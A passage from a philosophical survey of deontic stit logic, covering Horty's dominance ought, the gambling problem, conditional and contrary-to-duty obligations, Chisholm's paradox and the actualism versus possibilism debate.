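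There is also some reason to think inheritance is safer for "ought to be" than for "ought to do". Schroeder considers a bomber pilot who can end a war quickly by destroying an ammunition factory, though the same bomb will unavoidably destroy a school. Schroeder thinks that if it ought to be that the pilot drops a bomb that destroys the factory, then it ought to be that he drops one that destroys the school. It doesn't follow that anyone should advise him to destroy the school, or that he should aim to do so. Destroying the school is only a side effect, whereas gambling is a necessary means to winning, and Schroeder allows that even the "ought" of advice may extend to necessary means. So the gambling case relies on inheritance where it is most plausible, and I don't expect many opponents of the principle to reject it there. The pilot case is more of a problem for Horty's own replacement, the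 dominance ought, because it obeys SDL and therefore inheritance.

Bartha objects to the numbers because the value of a history is supposed to measure how good it is for everybody, including whoever takes the other side of the bet. If the bookmaker also starts with 5 dollars, the agent and the bookmaker end up with 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Assuming that their welfare counts equally and is proportional to money for such small sums, the total is 10 on all three histories. All three are then best, and since the agent does not gamble on k₃, the supposed duty to gamble disappears.

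Bartha does not think this saves the analysis, and offers a repaired case. A government must ban or allow research that may lead to cheap energy for everyone or to a nuclear disaster. Suppose cheap energy is worth 10, a ban 5 and disaster 0. No bookmaker gains from the disaster, so the totals do not cancel out. The best history is the one with cheap energy, so by the Meinong-Chisholm analysis the government ought to allow the research, however likely the disaster is.

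### One "ought" or two

The gambling problem concerns the conditions under which a duty exists. Philosophers of language have mostly argued about a different question, whether the English word "ought" has two meanings.

Schroeder thinks the two differ. In his example, Luckless Larry has lost his family, his job and his health insurance, and needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If anyone deserves to win the lottery, Larry does, so in an *evaluative* sense he ought to win it. But if Larry asks what he ought to do, "win the lottery" doesn't answer his question, because he is using "ought" in a *deliberative* sense. Schroeder identifies this sense by five features: it bears directly on advice, it settles the question of what to do, the agent is accountable for not complying, it implies that the agent can comply, and it is closely connected to obligation. He takes it to express a relation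 between an agent and an action.

Schroeder treats the stit analysis as a rival and calls it the "agency-in-the-prejacent" theory. The prejacent is the sentence to which "ought" applies. On this theory "ought" has one meaning, and the deliberative reading comes from a hidden "sees to it that" in "Larry wins the lottery". Schroeder objects that "It ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" contains the same sentence, so it should also have a deliberative reading, which he thinks it lacks. The passive causes a similar problem. Bill is the agent of the kissing in both "Bill kisses Lucy" and "Lucy is kissed by Bill", so if a hidden operator gives Bill a duty in one case, it should do so in the other.

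Finlay and Snedegar, in *One Ought Too Many* (2014), defend a single "ought" and doubt some of the evidence against this view. If a game-show host is about to reveal which contestant must kiss Lucy, "Lucy ought to be kissed by… Bill!" does seem to give Bill a duty. They also suggest that the passive of the stit sentence might really be "Bill's kissing Lucy ought to be seen to by Bill", though they admit that this doesn't help with "It ought to be that…". They prefer an explanation without the hidden operator, in which "ought" always compares a proposition with a set of alternatives. When the alternatives are things Bill could choose, such as kissing Lucy, hugging her or shaking her hand, the sentence can guide his deliberation. When they are Bill, Tom or Jack kissing her, the sentence evaluates outcomes. Passive sentences tend to suggest the second kind of set, because a speaker who chooses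 the longer form usually has a reason to shift the emphasis.

Finlay and Snedegar hold that the gambler's alternatives are to gamble and to refrain, since she cannot choose to win. An "ought" that applies to propositions therefore need not commit her to gambling, given a sensible way of ranking the two options. The gambling problem refutes only the combination of a propositional "ought" with the rule that only the best histories count. Finlay and Snedegar list Horty's book among the defences of a single "ought", but the book defends the Meinong-Chisholm analysis only against Geach and Harman, and then rejects it.

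Skibra accepts that the linguistic objections to the hidden operator are decisive but thinks the idea behind it was right. He proposes that listeners reinterpret the sentence under "ought" by adding an agent when it would not otherwise make sense there. The result again has an obligation operator in front of an agency operator. Skibra wants it to exclude accidents, as when Tom's resolve to kiss Bill makes him so nervous that he stumbles and lands on Bill mouth-first. Stit models contain no intentions, so they can't exclude such a case on the ground that Tom's intention led to the contact in the wrong way.

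Schroeder also uses a case of John Broome's against the view that duties are a kind of ought-to-be. Father Murphy's job is to baptise everyone in the parish who needs it, including Colleen. But it would be best for Colleen if Father O'Grady, the holiest available priest, baptised her instead. Plausibly, Murphy ought to baptise her and she ought to see to it that he doesn't. On the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, both duties would have to be fulfilled on the same best history, which is impossible. McNamara notes that Horty's replacement also rules out conflicting duties between agents, so it can't accommodate the case either.

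Dowell questions whether two uses of "ought" are enough. A gambler at a racetrack knows that Blue Blazer has usually beaten Exploder, and reasonably concludes that she ought to bet on Blue Blazer. A bystander who knows that someone has drugged Blue Blazer tells her that she ought to bet on Exploder. The bystander's "ought" matters for advice, but nobody could blame the gambler for failing to act on it before she heard it, so Schroeder's marks do not always occur together. Horty's bet does not raise this difficulty, because its outcome is still open when the agent has to choose, whereas the drugging is already settled when the gambler decides, and somebody can know about it.

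## The dominance ought: how an agent's obligations are computed

Horty's replacement for the Meinong-Chisholm analysis still starts from the values of histories, but uses them to rank the agent's actions. An agent can choose a cell but not a history within it, so Horty asks whether one action does at least as well as another whatever the other agents do. He rules out dominated actions, and the agent ought to see to whatever all the remaining actions guarantee.

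### From values to obligations

For an agent α at a moment m, the calculation has five steps.

1. Compare sets of histories by value. For sets X and Y of histories through m, X ≤ Y if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y. No history in X is then better than any history in Y. X < Y if X ≤ Y holds and Y ≤ X does not.
2. Form the states. Pick one available action for each agent other than α, and take the histories that belong to all of these actions. Each such combination is a state, and State(α, m) is the set of all of them. If no other agent has a choice at m, the only state is H_m, the set of all histories through m.
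3. Compare α's actions state by state. K′ does at least as well as K, written K ≼ K′, if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. K′ dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ≼ K′ holds and K′ ≼ K does not.
4. Keep the optimal actions. Optimal(α, m) contains every action in Choice(α, m) that no other available action dominates.
5. Read off the obligations. ⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in every optimal action.

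Step 3 relies on the independence of agents, which guarantees that each of α's actions shares at least one history with each state. As with "ought to be", only the order of the values matters, not the distances between them.

One action can dominate another by doing better in some states and no worse in the rest. Suppose a bet pays 10 dollars if the agent wins and returns the 5-dollar stake if the agent loses. Betting dominates keeping the 5 dollars, because it can't turn out worse and may turn out better, so the agent ought to bet. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, notes that Horty calls this relation "strong" dominance, while game theorists usually call it "weak" dominance and reserve "strong" for an action that does strictly better in every state.

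If α has finitely many actions, at least one is optimal. Suppose none were. Then every action would have another that dominates it, so one could keep moving from an action to one that dominates it forever. Dominance is transitive and no action dominates itself, so this sequence would never repeat an action, which is impossible with finitely many actions.

An agent with infinitely many actions may have no optimal one. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives the example of an agent who can pick any natural number, where larger numbers are better. Every pick is dominated, yet it seems the agent ought at least to pick a number above 2. Horty's general definition gives this result. ⊙[α cstit: A] is true if, for every action K that does not guarantee A, there is an action K′ that dominates K and guarantees A, and every action that does at least as well as K′ also guarantees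 A. Picking 3 serves as K′ for the numbers up to 2. The agent has no duty to pick an even number, because for every even number there is a better odd one.

### The bet again, and a case with two states

In the original gambling problem, the agent can either bet 5 dollars, ending up with 10 or 0, or keep the 5. No other agent is involved, so the only state is H_m, and step 3 compares {10, 0} with {5}. Neither action dominates the other, because gambling can yield 10, which is more than 5, or 0, which is less. Both actions are therefore optimal. Gambling guarantees G ("the agent gambles") and keeping the money guarantees ¬G, so neither ⊙[α cstit: G] nor ⊙[α cstit: ¬G] is true.

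One of the strange results from the previous analysis remains. The agent still "ought" to see to it that she does not see to it that she wins, because this is settled and both optimal actions guarantee every settled truth. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, a 2020 paper on self-driving cars, explains that the dominance ought uses cstit instead of dstit because the resulting logic is simpler. The strange result is one drawback of that choice.

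The gambling problem has only one state, so it does not show what the states are for. Suppose a doctor has to prescribe either an old drug (K₁) or a new one (K₂), and at the same moment a nurse decides whether to stay on the ward for the night. Each combination leads to one history, with these values:

| | The nurse stays (S₁) | The nurse leaves (S₂) |
|---|---|---|
| **K₁: old drug** | 4 | 1 |
| **K₂: new drug** | 5 | 2 |

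As plain sets of values, {4, 1} and {5, 2} can't be ranked. K₁ ≤ K₂ fails because the old drug with the nurse present (4) is better than the new drug without her (2), and K₂ ≤ K₁ fails because 5 is more than 4. But the first comparison counts the nurse's staying in the old drug's favor, even though the doctor's prescription does not affect whether she stays. Compared state by state, the new drug is better whether she stays (5 against 4) or leaves (2 against 1). K₂ therefore dominates K₁ and is the only optimal action, so the doctor ought to prescribe the new drug.

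Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning. An option that is better in every possible case is the better option, even if nobody knows which case is actual. Ruhr University Bochum's notes illustrate it with a student who can study or slack while an administrator assigns either a strict examiner or an easy one. Studying is better under each examiner, even though slacking under the easy one may be better than studying under the strict one.

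### Agents and chance

Suppose the nurse is replaced by an automatic monitor that, at the moment of the prescription, either starts up or fails at random. The four histories and their values stay the same. But a monitor is not an agent, so no one else's choices can form states, and the only state is H_m again. Step 3 is then a comparison of {4, 1} with {5, 2} as plain sets. They are incomparable, so both drugs are optimal and the doctor is no longer obligated to prescribe the new one.

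This is hard to defend, because the new drug is better whether or not the monitor works, and the doctor's reasons are the same whether a person or a machine settles the matter. Someone who builds a model therefore has to decide what counts as an agent, and the agent's obligations depend on that decision. As a first approximation, Horty treats other agents' choices as the only independent influences on an outcome, but he acknowledges that this leaves out nature and the later choices of other agents.

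McNamara also points out that, under Horty's definition, a set of histories is as good as itself only if all its members have the same value. Gambling, for example, is not as good as gambling, because 10 is not less than or equal to 0. He asks whether the openness of the future really implies that some actions are not as good as themselves. Dominance still behaves properly as an ordering, but a single state in which both actions leave the same thing to chance is enough to cancel an obligation. Suppose the new drug is better than the old one if the nurse stays, and that if she leaves, each drug leads to either 10 or 0 by chance. The new drug seems preferable, since it is better in one state and no different in the other, but it does not dominate the old one because {10, 0} ≤ {10, 0} is false by Horty's definition.

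Bartha's reply is to widen the notion of an independent cause so that it covers chance processes as well as agents. A process such as a coin toss divides the histories through m by its result, much as an agent's choice does. It has to meet three conditions:

- The result comes about at m. Histories that separate only later must agree on it.
- Every result is possible together with every combination of the agents' actions.
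- If an agent had acted differently, the result would have been the same.

Each state is then a combination of the other agents' choices and the results of all such processes, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. In the monitor case this gives two states, one in which the monitor works and one in which it fails, and the obligation to prescribe the new drug holds again.

The third condition does most of the work. The Bochum notes give an example of Horty's about a student who may study or slack and may then pass or fail:

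| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 4 | 0 |
| **Slack** | 6 | 2 |

If "pass" and "fail" were states, slacking would dominate studying, and the student would have a duty to slack. The second condition doesn't exclude these states, because all four combinations of choice and result are possible. But a student who slacked and failed might have passed by studying, so the result depends on the choice and cannot serve as a state. If the exam takes place later, its result also fails the first condition. A coin tossed only if the gambler accepts the bet has no result when the gambler declines, so its results cannot serve as states either.

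Bartha restricts the proposal to well-understood devices such as coins, dice and cards, whose probabilities are uncontroversial. Dominance doesn't use probabilities, so any process that meets the three conditions would work here. The modeller must still use judgement to supply facts about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, because stit models don't contain them. But whether a monitor's fault depends on the prescription is a question about the world, and it is easier to answer sensibly than whether a monitor is an agent.

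### Which principles hold

*Agency and obligation* already shows that the dominance ought is a normal modal operator, which means it obeys the axiom K and the rule of necessitation from standard deontic logic (SDL). It also obeys the axiom D and some principles that SDL cannot express. The reasons in the table assume that at least one action is optimal.

| Principle | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| If B follows from A, then ⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: B] | B is true on every history on which A is true, so an action that guarantees A guarantees B |
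| ⊙[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊙[α cstit: B] → ⊙[α cstit: A ∧ B] | Every optimal action guarantees both |
| □A → ⊙[α cstit: A] | Every action guarantees what is settled |
| ¬(⊙[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊙[α cstit: ¬A]) | No action guarantees both A and ¬A |
| ¬(⊙[α cstit: A] ∧ ⊙[β cstit: ¬A]) | By independence, α and β can both act optimally on one history, and A can't be both true and false there |
| ⊙[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A] | Any optimal action is one by which α can guarantee A |
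| ◇⊙[α cstit: A] → □⊙[α cstit: A] | The optimal actions at m are the same for every history through m |

The sixth is a fairly demanding form of "ought implies can", because it requires an action that guarantees A, not just some history on which A comes true. It also explains why the doctor in the two-drug case has no duty to bring about the outcome worth 5, because that outcome also depends on the nurse.

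The fifth, that different agents' obligations never clash, is more contentious. It rules out the case of Father Murphy and Colleen. It follows from a single scale of value and independence, not from any argument that such clashes are impossible in morality.

The dominance ought and the Meinong-Chisholm analysis also each yield an obligation that the other rejects. In the gambling problem, only the Meinong-Chisholm analysis yields an obligation to gamble. Now suppose an agent must choose between a certain 10 dollars and a bet that pays 10 dollars or nothing. The certain payment dominates the bet, so on Horty's analysis she ought to take it. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis yields no such obligation, because the history in which she wins the bet is also among the best, and she doesn't take the certain payment in that history. Because it considers only the best histories, the Meinong-Chisholm analysis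 requires too much risk in the first case and permits a pointless risk in the second.

### Posting the letter or burning it

Obligations in Horty's logic, as in SDL, are closed under logical consequence, so Ross's paradox arises in both: "you ought to post the letter" implies "you ought to post it or burn it".

This seems to contradict a claim, reported in Murakami's slides, that stit theory avoids the paradox. That claim depends on requiring a "real" choice, as dstit does. But Murakami's own axioms make Horty's operator normal, so the inference is valid for that operator regardless of dstit. A stit logician who wants to block the inference has to build the real-choice requirement into the obligation itself.

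Bentzen tries a deliberative ought, which holds when every optimal action guarantees A and A is not settled. Suppose the agent can only post the letter or burn it, and posting is better. The agent then ought to post it in the deliberative sense. But it is settled that the agent will post it or burn it, so "post it or burn it" is not a deliberative duty, and the inference from "ought to post it" to "ought to post it or burn it" fails.

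Requiring a real choice blocks the inference only when "posted or burned" is settled. If the letter could also end up neither posted nor burned, for example because the agent can leave it in a drawer, then "posted or burned" is no longer settled and the inference goes through again. Since this is nearly always possible, Bentzen rejects the solution, and he thinks the same criticism applies to the treatment of imperatives in Belnap, Perloff and Xu's *Facing the Future*. Murakami also finds that the paradox returns, in his case once one adds that the agent is able to carry out the command. The two added conditions are equivalent here. Given a duty to post the letter, the agent already has an action that guarantees "posted or burned", so the agent is able to see to it in the dstit sense exactly when it isn't settled.

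Horty's logic does not imply that burning the letter is acceptable. If posting and burning exclude each other, the duty to post implies a duty not to burn, and an agent who burns the letter violates both. The problem arises when the derived duty to post or burn is stated in English. Bentzen points out that "you must post it or burn it" suggests "you may post it or burn it", which in turn suggests that you may do either, including burn it. Horty's logic doesn't validate the last step. Bentzen thinks that ordinary speakers are right to accept it and that the mistake is the earlier inference from "you must post it" to "you must post it or burn it".

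A common defence is that the weaker statement is true but unhelpful, as when someone who knows that the stapler is in the office says that it is in the office or the photocopying room. Bentzen answers with an employer who tells an employee that she may work through July, when in fact she may work or take a holiday. The employer has hidden a right from her. The stapler comparison fails because a permission to do either of two things gives her more than a permission to do one. This is a good answer for permissions, but it is less clear that it applies to Ross's original inference, which is about obligations, and the closure principle is useful enough elsewhere that there is good reason to keep it. Bentzen's own logic blocks the inference but abandons the dominance ought. It applies "must" and "may" to types of action instead of propositions, and treats "post or burn" as a type that takes two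 performances to exemplify, one of each kind.

### Too few obligations

McNamara's main objection to the dominance ought is that it hardly ever obliges anyone to do anything. Suppose someone has to keep an appointment and can only get there by car. At every junction on the way, another driver could run a red light and kill them. For a single junction the values might look like this:

| | The other driver stops | The other driver runs the light |
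|---|---|---|
| **Drive to the appointment** | 10 | 0 |
| **Stay at home** | 5 | 4 |

Driving is better if the other driver stops, and otherwise staying at home is better. Neither action dominates the other, so the agent has no duty to keep the appointment. Other people can interfere with most duties that take any time or effort to fulfil, so by this reasoning most of those duties don't exist.

The example has nearly the same structure as the gambling problem, where having no obligation seemed right. In both, the agent chooses between an option that may turn out very well or very badly and a safer one whose outcome falls in between. But a coin often lands tails, whereas drivers rarely run red lights, and the models cannot represent that difference. Horty leaves probabilities out because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless, particularly for other people's choices. McNamara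 agrees that the driver has no numerical probabilities to go on. He also accepts that Horty's verdict would be reasonable for someone who knew only what the model contains. But people ordinarily know more, and he concludes that they either rely on something in addition to dominance or don't rely on dominance at all.

One could add a stronger rule for choosing among the optimal actions. Any rule that ranks a dominated action below the action that dominates it will keep all of Horty's obligations and may add others. Bartha works out an example using maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. When neither of two actions dominates the other, maximin obliges the gambler to keep the 5 dollars. It also obliges the driver to stay at home, since the worst outcome there is 4 and the worst on the road is 0. Such additional obligations are an improvement only if they are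 correct. Other rules use expected value, as *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) does, and need the probabilities that Horty wanted to avoid.

Bentzen proposes a solution that needs no probabilities, based on the idea that agents often trust one another not to choose dominated actions. In the table, stopping dominates running the light for the other driver, because it is better whether the first person drives (10 against 0) or stays at home (5 against 4). If the first person trusts the other driver to act on this, the column for running the light can be removed. Driving is better in the one remaining state, so the first person again has a duty to keep the appointment.

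An agent's obligations can also depend on trusting another agent's trust. In one of Bentzen's examples, a doctor needs to fetch medicine from a distant town and a guide has to decide whether to come along. Abandoning the journey is a bad choice for the doctor whatever the guide does, but the guide is useful only if the doctor sets out. The guide's duty to come depends on trusting the doctor to go. The doctor's duty to take the river, the best route if the guide comes, depends on trusting the guide to trust her. The formal procedure removes every agent's dominated actions at once, then repeats on those that remain. If it removed them one at a time, the result could depend on the order. No round restores an action, so obligations can only accumulate.

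This seems to be the best reply to McNamara's example, and a fairly natural one, since people do explain their willingness to drive by saying that other drivers generally stop. But it requires the agents to know one another's options and agree on the values, as Bentzen acknowledges. It also works only against dangers that come from agents who have a reason not to cause them. A burst tyre could kill the driver just as a stranger could. Even if Bartha's proposal turns the tyre into a source of states, the tyre has no dominated actions to remove, so the duty to keep the appointment disappears again.

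### Does the logic presuppose utilitarianism?

Horty says his theory is broadly utilitarian, and Bartha considers this perhaps the book's main limitation. Users of the logic sometimes describe it the same way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), who apply it to self-driving cars in *Algorithmic Ethics*, call it "the deontic logic of utility maximization in non-deterministic systems". Someone who thinks promises bind even when breaking them would do more good might conclude that the logic is no use to them.

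van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, show that the conclusion would be too hasty. Their models have no values. Instead, for each agent, some worlds are ideal, where a world corresponds to a moment paired with a history. An agent ought to see to A if A is true at all the worlds that are ideal for that agent. Four conditions tie the ideal worlds to the agent's choices:

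- The ideal worlds all belong to the present moment, not to the past or future.
- At least one of the agent's available choices contains only ideal worlds.
- Which worlds are ideal is the same from every point of view within the moment.
- A choice that contains one ideal world contains nothing but ideal worlds.

Together, they amount to marking at least one of the agent's choices as ideal. The agent then ought to see to whatever every marked choice guarantees. This is the fifth step of Horty's procedure without the first four, and the marks need not come from adding up anyone's welfare. For example, one could mark "keep the promise" as the only ideal choice because it is a promise.

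van Berkel and Lyon prove that their axioms are sound and complete for these models, i.e. that the axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all of them. They also show how to turn the value-free models into utilitarian ones while preserving validity. For a single moment with finitely many agents and choices, a simple version of the translation is easy to check. Give a history the value 1 if every agent makes an ideal choice on it, and 0 otherwise. Consider one agent, and take a state in which all the others choose ideally. In that state an ideal choice leads to 1 and any other choice to 0. In every other state all the histories have the value 0. So each ideal choice dominates each choice that isn't ideal, no ideal choice dominates another, and the optimal actions are exactly the ones marked as ideal. Murakami has a related result: any consistent formula in a simplified version of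 Horty's logic has a finite model that uses only the values 0 and 1.

The principles governing the dominance ought therefore do not depend on utilitarianism. The numbers can represent a judgment about which actions are right without explaining it, and Bentzen likewise reads them as legal or moral evaluations, not as anybody's preferences. However, in van Berkel and Lyon's models every agent always has an ideal choice, and by independence all the agents can make ideal choices together. A moral theory that allows inescapable dilemmas, or duties that set one agent against another, conflicts with these conditions whether or not it is utilitarian. Leaving out the values also has a practical drawback, because an agent can then no longer use the first four steps to work out which choices are optimal and needs another way to do so.

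Two values are enough for a single moment, but Van Berkel and Lyon argue that they can cause problems once the model includes time. If an agent's mistake rules out every history worth 1, all the remaining histories are worth 0, so every action is optimal and the agent's only obligations are to see to what is already settled. The model needs at least a second-best value to represent what an agent ought to do after doing wrong.

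## Conditional obligations, broken obligations and the passage of time

The dominance ought gives an agent's duties at one moment, taking into account every history through that moment. Many duties hold only on a condition, such as a duty to apologise if one is late. Horty represents these by restricting the calculation to the histories on which the condition is true. Other duties arise only after an agent has broken an earlier one. For these, Horty repeats the calculation at a later moment, when fewer histories remain.

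### The conditional ought

The formula ⊙([α cstit: A]/B) means that, if B, α ought to see to it that A. Let |B| be the set of histories through m on which B is true. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set it out, the definition changes Horty's procedure as follows:

- An action counts as available only if B is true on at least one of its histories.
- K′ does at least as well as K, given B, if K ∩ S ∩ |B| ≤ K′ ∩ S ∩ |B| for every state S.
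- An available action is optimal, given B, if no other available action dominates it in this restricted comparison. The formula is true if every such action guarantees A.

Because of chance, an agent may have no action available now that guarantees B, although later choices could still make B true.

The gambling problem shows how the conditional ought differs from an ordinary "if … then". Let B be "the agent does not lose the bet", which is true on k₁ (she gambles and wins 10) and k₃ (she keeps her 5), but not on k₂ (she gambles and loses everything). Given B, gambling yields 10 and not gambling yields 5, so gambling is the only optimal action and ⊙([α cstit: G]/B) is true. In B → ⊙[α cstit: G], the ought still depends on all three histories. This formula is false on k₁, because B is true there and the agent has no unconditional duty to gamble. It is true on k₂ only because B is false there,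 which also makes B → ⊙[α cstit: ¬G] true.

The definition has a problem when the condition rules out some combinations of choices but not others. Where K ∩ S ∩ |B| is empty, there is nothing to compare, so the inequality holds automatically. In the following table, a dash marks a combination on which B is false.

| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K₁** | 1 | – | 2 |
| **K₂** | 2 | 1 | – |
| **K₃** | – | 2 | 1 |

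K₂ dominates K₁ because S₁ is the only state where they can be compared, and K₂ does better there. For similar reasons, K₃ dominates K₂ and K₁ dominates K₃. No action is therefore optimal given B, which makes every formula obligatory given B, including contradictions. This can't happen if B depends only on what the other agents choose, because independence then ensures that each action has a history in every state that B leaves open.

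### When reasoning by cases fails

Even if α ought to see to A when B is true, and also when B is false, it doesn't follow that α ought to see to A unconditionally. In Horty's example, a student can study or slack. Studying has a value of 4 with a pass and 0 with a fail, while slacking has a value of 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail. The student ought to slack given a pass, and also given a fail. But without a condition, neither action dominates, so the student has no duty to slack.

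Neither of the two conditional duties reflects that studying makes a pass more likely. Ruhr University Bochum's notes give an expected value of 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking, using invented probabilities of passing of 0.8 for a student who studies and 0.1 for one who slacks.

The inference can fail even when the condition is independent of the agent's choice. Suppose a friend is about to walk to either the north or the south gate of a park, and the agent can go to either gate or stay at home.

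| | Friend goes north | Friend goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Go north** | 10 | 0 |
| **Go south** | 0 | 10 |
| **Stay at home** | 5 | 5 |

If the friend goes north, the agent ought to go north, and if the friend goes south, the agent ought to go south. In each case, the agent therefore ought to leave home. But none of the three actions dominates another, so the agent has no unconditional duty to leave home. The inference from the two cases to an unconditional duty fails because a different action is best in each case. It would hold if a single action did at least as well as staying at home in both cases.

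The Bochum notes also discuss Newcomb's puzzle. A being that predicts choices with 90 per cent accuracy has filled a closed box. It put in €1,000,000 if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take an open box containing €1,000. The contents are therefore correlated with the choice, but the choice doesn't cause them. The expected value is €900,000 for taking only the closed box and €101,000 for taking both. In a stit model, however, the contents are already settled when the player chooses, so all histories through that moment agree on them. Taking both boxes yields €1,000 more either way, so the player ought to take both, however accurate the predictor is.

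### Chisholm's paradox

A duty that applies once someone has broken another duty is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", standard deontic logic (SDL) yields a contradiction:

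1. ○g (premise)
2. ○(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → ○¬t (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. ○g → ○t (from 2, by axiom K)
6. ○t (from 1 and 5)
7. ○¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬○¬t (from 6, by axiom D), which contradicts 7

The story is consistent, and none of its four sentences seems to follow from the others. Rewriting the second or third premise removes the contradiction, but the rewritten premise then follows from another. If the second premise becomes g → ○t, it follows from ¬g. If the third becomes ○(¬g → ¬t), it follows from ○g, because g implies ¬g → ¬t.

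Stit logic can place the two conflicting duties at different moments. The EASSS slides present an example that Horty takes from Richmond Thomason, in which an agent ought to fly to visit an aunt. At m₁ the agent either boards the plane or doesn't. If she doesn't, she reaches a later moment m₂, where she can phone to say she isn't coming.

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | She boards the plane | 10 |
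| h₂ | She does not board, and telephones | 4 |
| h₃ | She does not board, and stays silent | 0 |

At m₁ the comparison is between {10} and {4, 0}, so she ought to board. She makes no such call on h₁, so at m₁ she also ought to see to it that she doesn't make it. At m₂ only h₂ and h₃ remain, so the comparison is between {4} and {0}, and she ought to telephone. The duty not to call and the duty to call correspond to lines 6 and 7 of Chisholm's derivation, but they never hold at the same moment, so they don't violate axiom D. The slides use the operator for "ought to be", and the dominance ought gives the same duties.

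The conditional ought does not help here. Given that she does not board, her only available action at m₁ is {h₂, h₃}, which doesn't guarantee a call, so ⊙([α cstit: she telephones]/she does not board) is false at m₁. The rule has to be that if she does not board, then *at the next moment* she ought to telephone.

Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, points out that some contrary-to-duty cases have no later moment to appeal to. In a familiar example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, a cottage must have no fence, but any fence must be white. Suppose the owner decides on the fence and its colour in one choice, with values of 10 for no fence, 4 for a white one and 0 for a black one. The conditional ought gives the right result, that if there is a fence, the owner ought to make it white. But this duty is only conditional. Even on the history where the owner puts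 up a fence, the only unconditional duty at that moment is to have none.

### Why two values are not enough

Van Berkel also proves that histories valued only 1 or 0 can't represent some ordinary sequences of duties, as he and Lyon had already argued. In his scenario, John and Paul have fallen out, and each ought to try to work things out. They succeed only if both try. If they succeed, each ought later to thank the other, and if they fail, each ought later to get help from friends. The two men could break any of these duties.

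Suppose every history has the value 1 or 0, and consider the histories on which both try. There are two possibilities.

- All of them have the value 1. After a success, no history is then better than another, and nobody has a duty to give thanks.
- At least one has the value 0. John's trying dominates his not trying, so if Paul tries and John does not, every history must have the value 0. By the same reasoning about Paul, every history on which only John tries has the value 0. Since John's trying must also be at least as good when Paul does not try, every history on which neither tries has the value 0 as well. After that failure nobody has a duty to get help.

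Using more values solves the problem, but van Berkel's assignment needs a change because he gives the same values, 2 and 1, to histories on which one man tries and to those on which neither does. As McNamara noticed, {2, 1} ≤ {2, 1} is false by Horty's definition, so trying no longer dominates not trying. Six values work if histories get 6 or 5 when both men try, 4 or 3 when one does, and 2 or 1 when neither does. A history gets the lower number of its pair only if both men neglect the later duty.

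One could keep two values and reassign them to histories at each moment. Horty prefers to give each history one fixed value because this seems more natural and already allows for duties after a breach. Van Berkel's result supports that choice, provided the scale has enough values. He leaves open how conditional oughts behave when added to a stit logic with explicit temporal operators.

### Plans, and Professor Procrastinate

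In the travel example, the agent's duty at m₁ didn't depend on what she would do at m₂, because boarding was better than either alternative. Often, though, an agent's duty now does depend on what she would do later. In a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a colleague asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if she agreed and wrote the review (10, say), second best if she declined so that someone else could write it (5), and worst if she agreed and never wrote it (0). But if she agreed, she would never write it.

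*Possibilists* hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* hold that she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Possibilist advice will predictably lead to the worst outcome if she follows only the first half of it, while actualism lets her escape a duty by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a guest at an ex-partner's wedding could be pleasant but would in fact get drunk and ruin the day.

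The dominance ought supports neither side. Agreeing could yield 10 or 0 and declining yields 5, as in the gambling problem, so both actions are optimal. But this treats the professor's later choice like a coin toss, even though she could choose to write the review.

Horty's chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001) therefore compares whole plans. A *strategy* is a function that assigns to each moment it covers one of the actions available to the agent at that moment. Dominance between strategies replaces dominance between actions. The professor can agree and write (10), agree and not write (0), or decline (5). The first plan dominates the other two, so in the strategic sense she ought to agree and to write the review. This is the possibilist's answer, as expected, because the ranking covers everything she is able to do.

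The conditional ought can express something close to the actualist's answer. Given that she doesn't write a review, agreeing yields {0} and declining yields {5}, so she ought to decline. This conditional duty is consistent with her strategic duty to agree and write. The logic doesn't settle which duty she should act on when she answers her colleague, because that depends on whether she may take her future failure to write as given.

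Actualists can't use Horty's operator for their full position. They usually accept that the professor ought to agree and write the review, since that is the best option, but also that she ought not to agree. Under Horty's operator, like any operator that obeys inheritance, a duty to agree and write implies a duty to agree. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace the debate to an argument in the deontic logic literature that utilitarianism is incoherent. They also discuss *securitism*, on which an agent's duties depend on what she can now ensure she does later. If the professor can't now ensure that she will write the review, a securitist will tell her to decline. If she could commit herself to writing it, perhaps by leaving a large deposit with the editor, the securitist would tell her to agree.

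### Do obligations carry over?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ask which duties survive from one moment to the next. Let XA mean that A is true at the next moment, and FA that A is true now or later. They reject two plausible patterns:

- ⊙[α cstit: XA] → X⊙[α cstit: A]. If α ought to ensure that A is true next, then next α ought to ensure A.
- If α ought to ensure FA and does not do so now, but will still be able to at the next moment, then at that moment α still ought to ensure FA.

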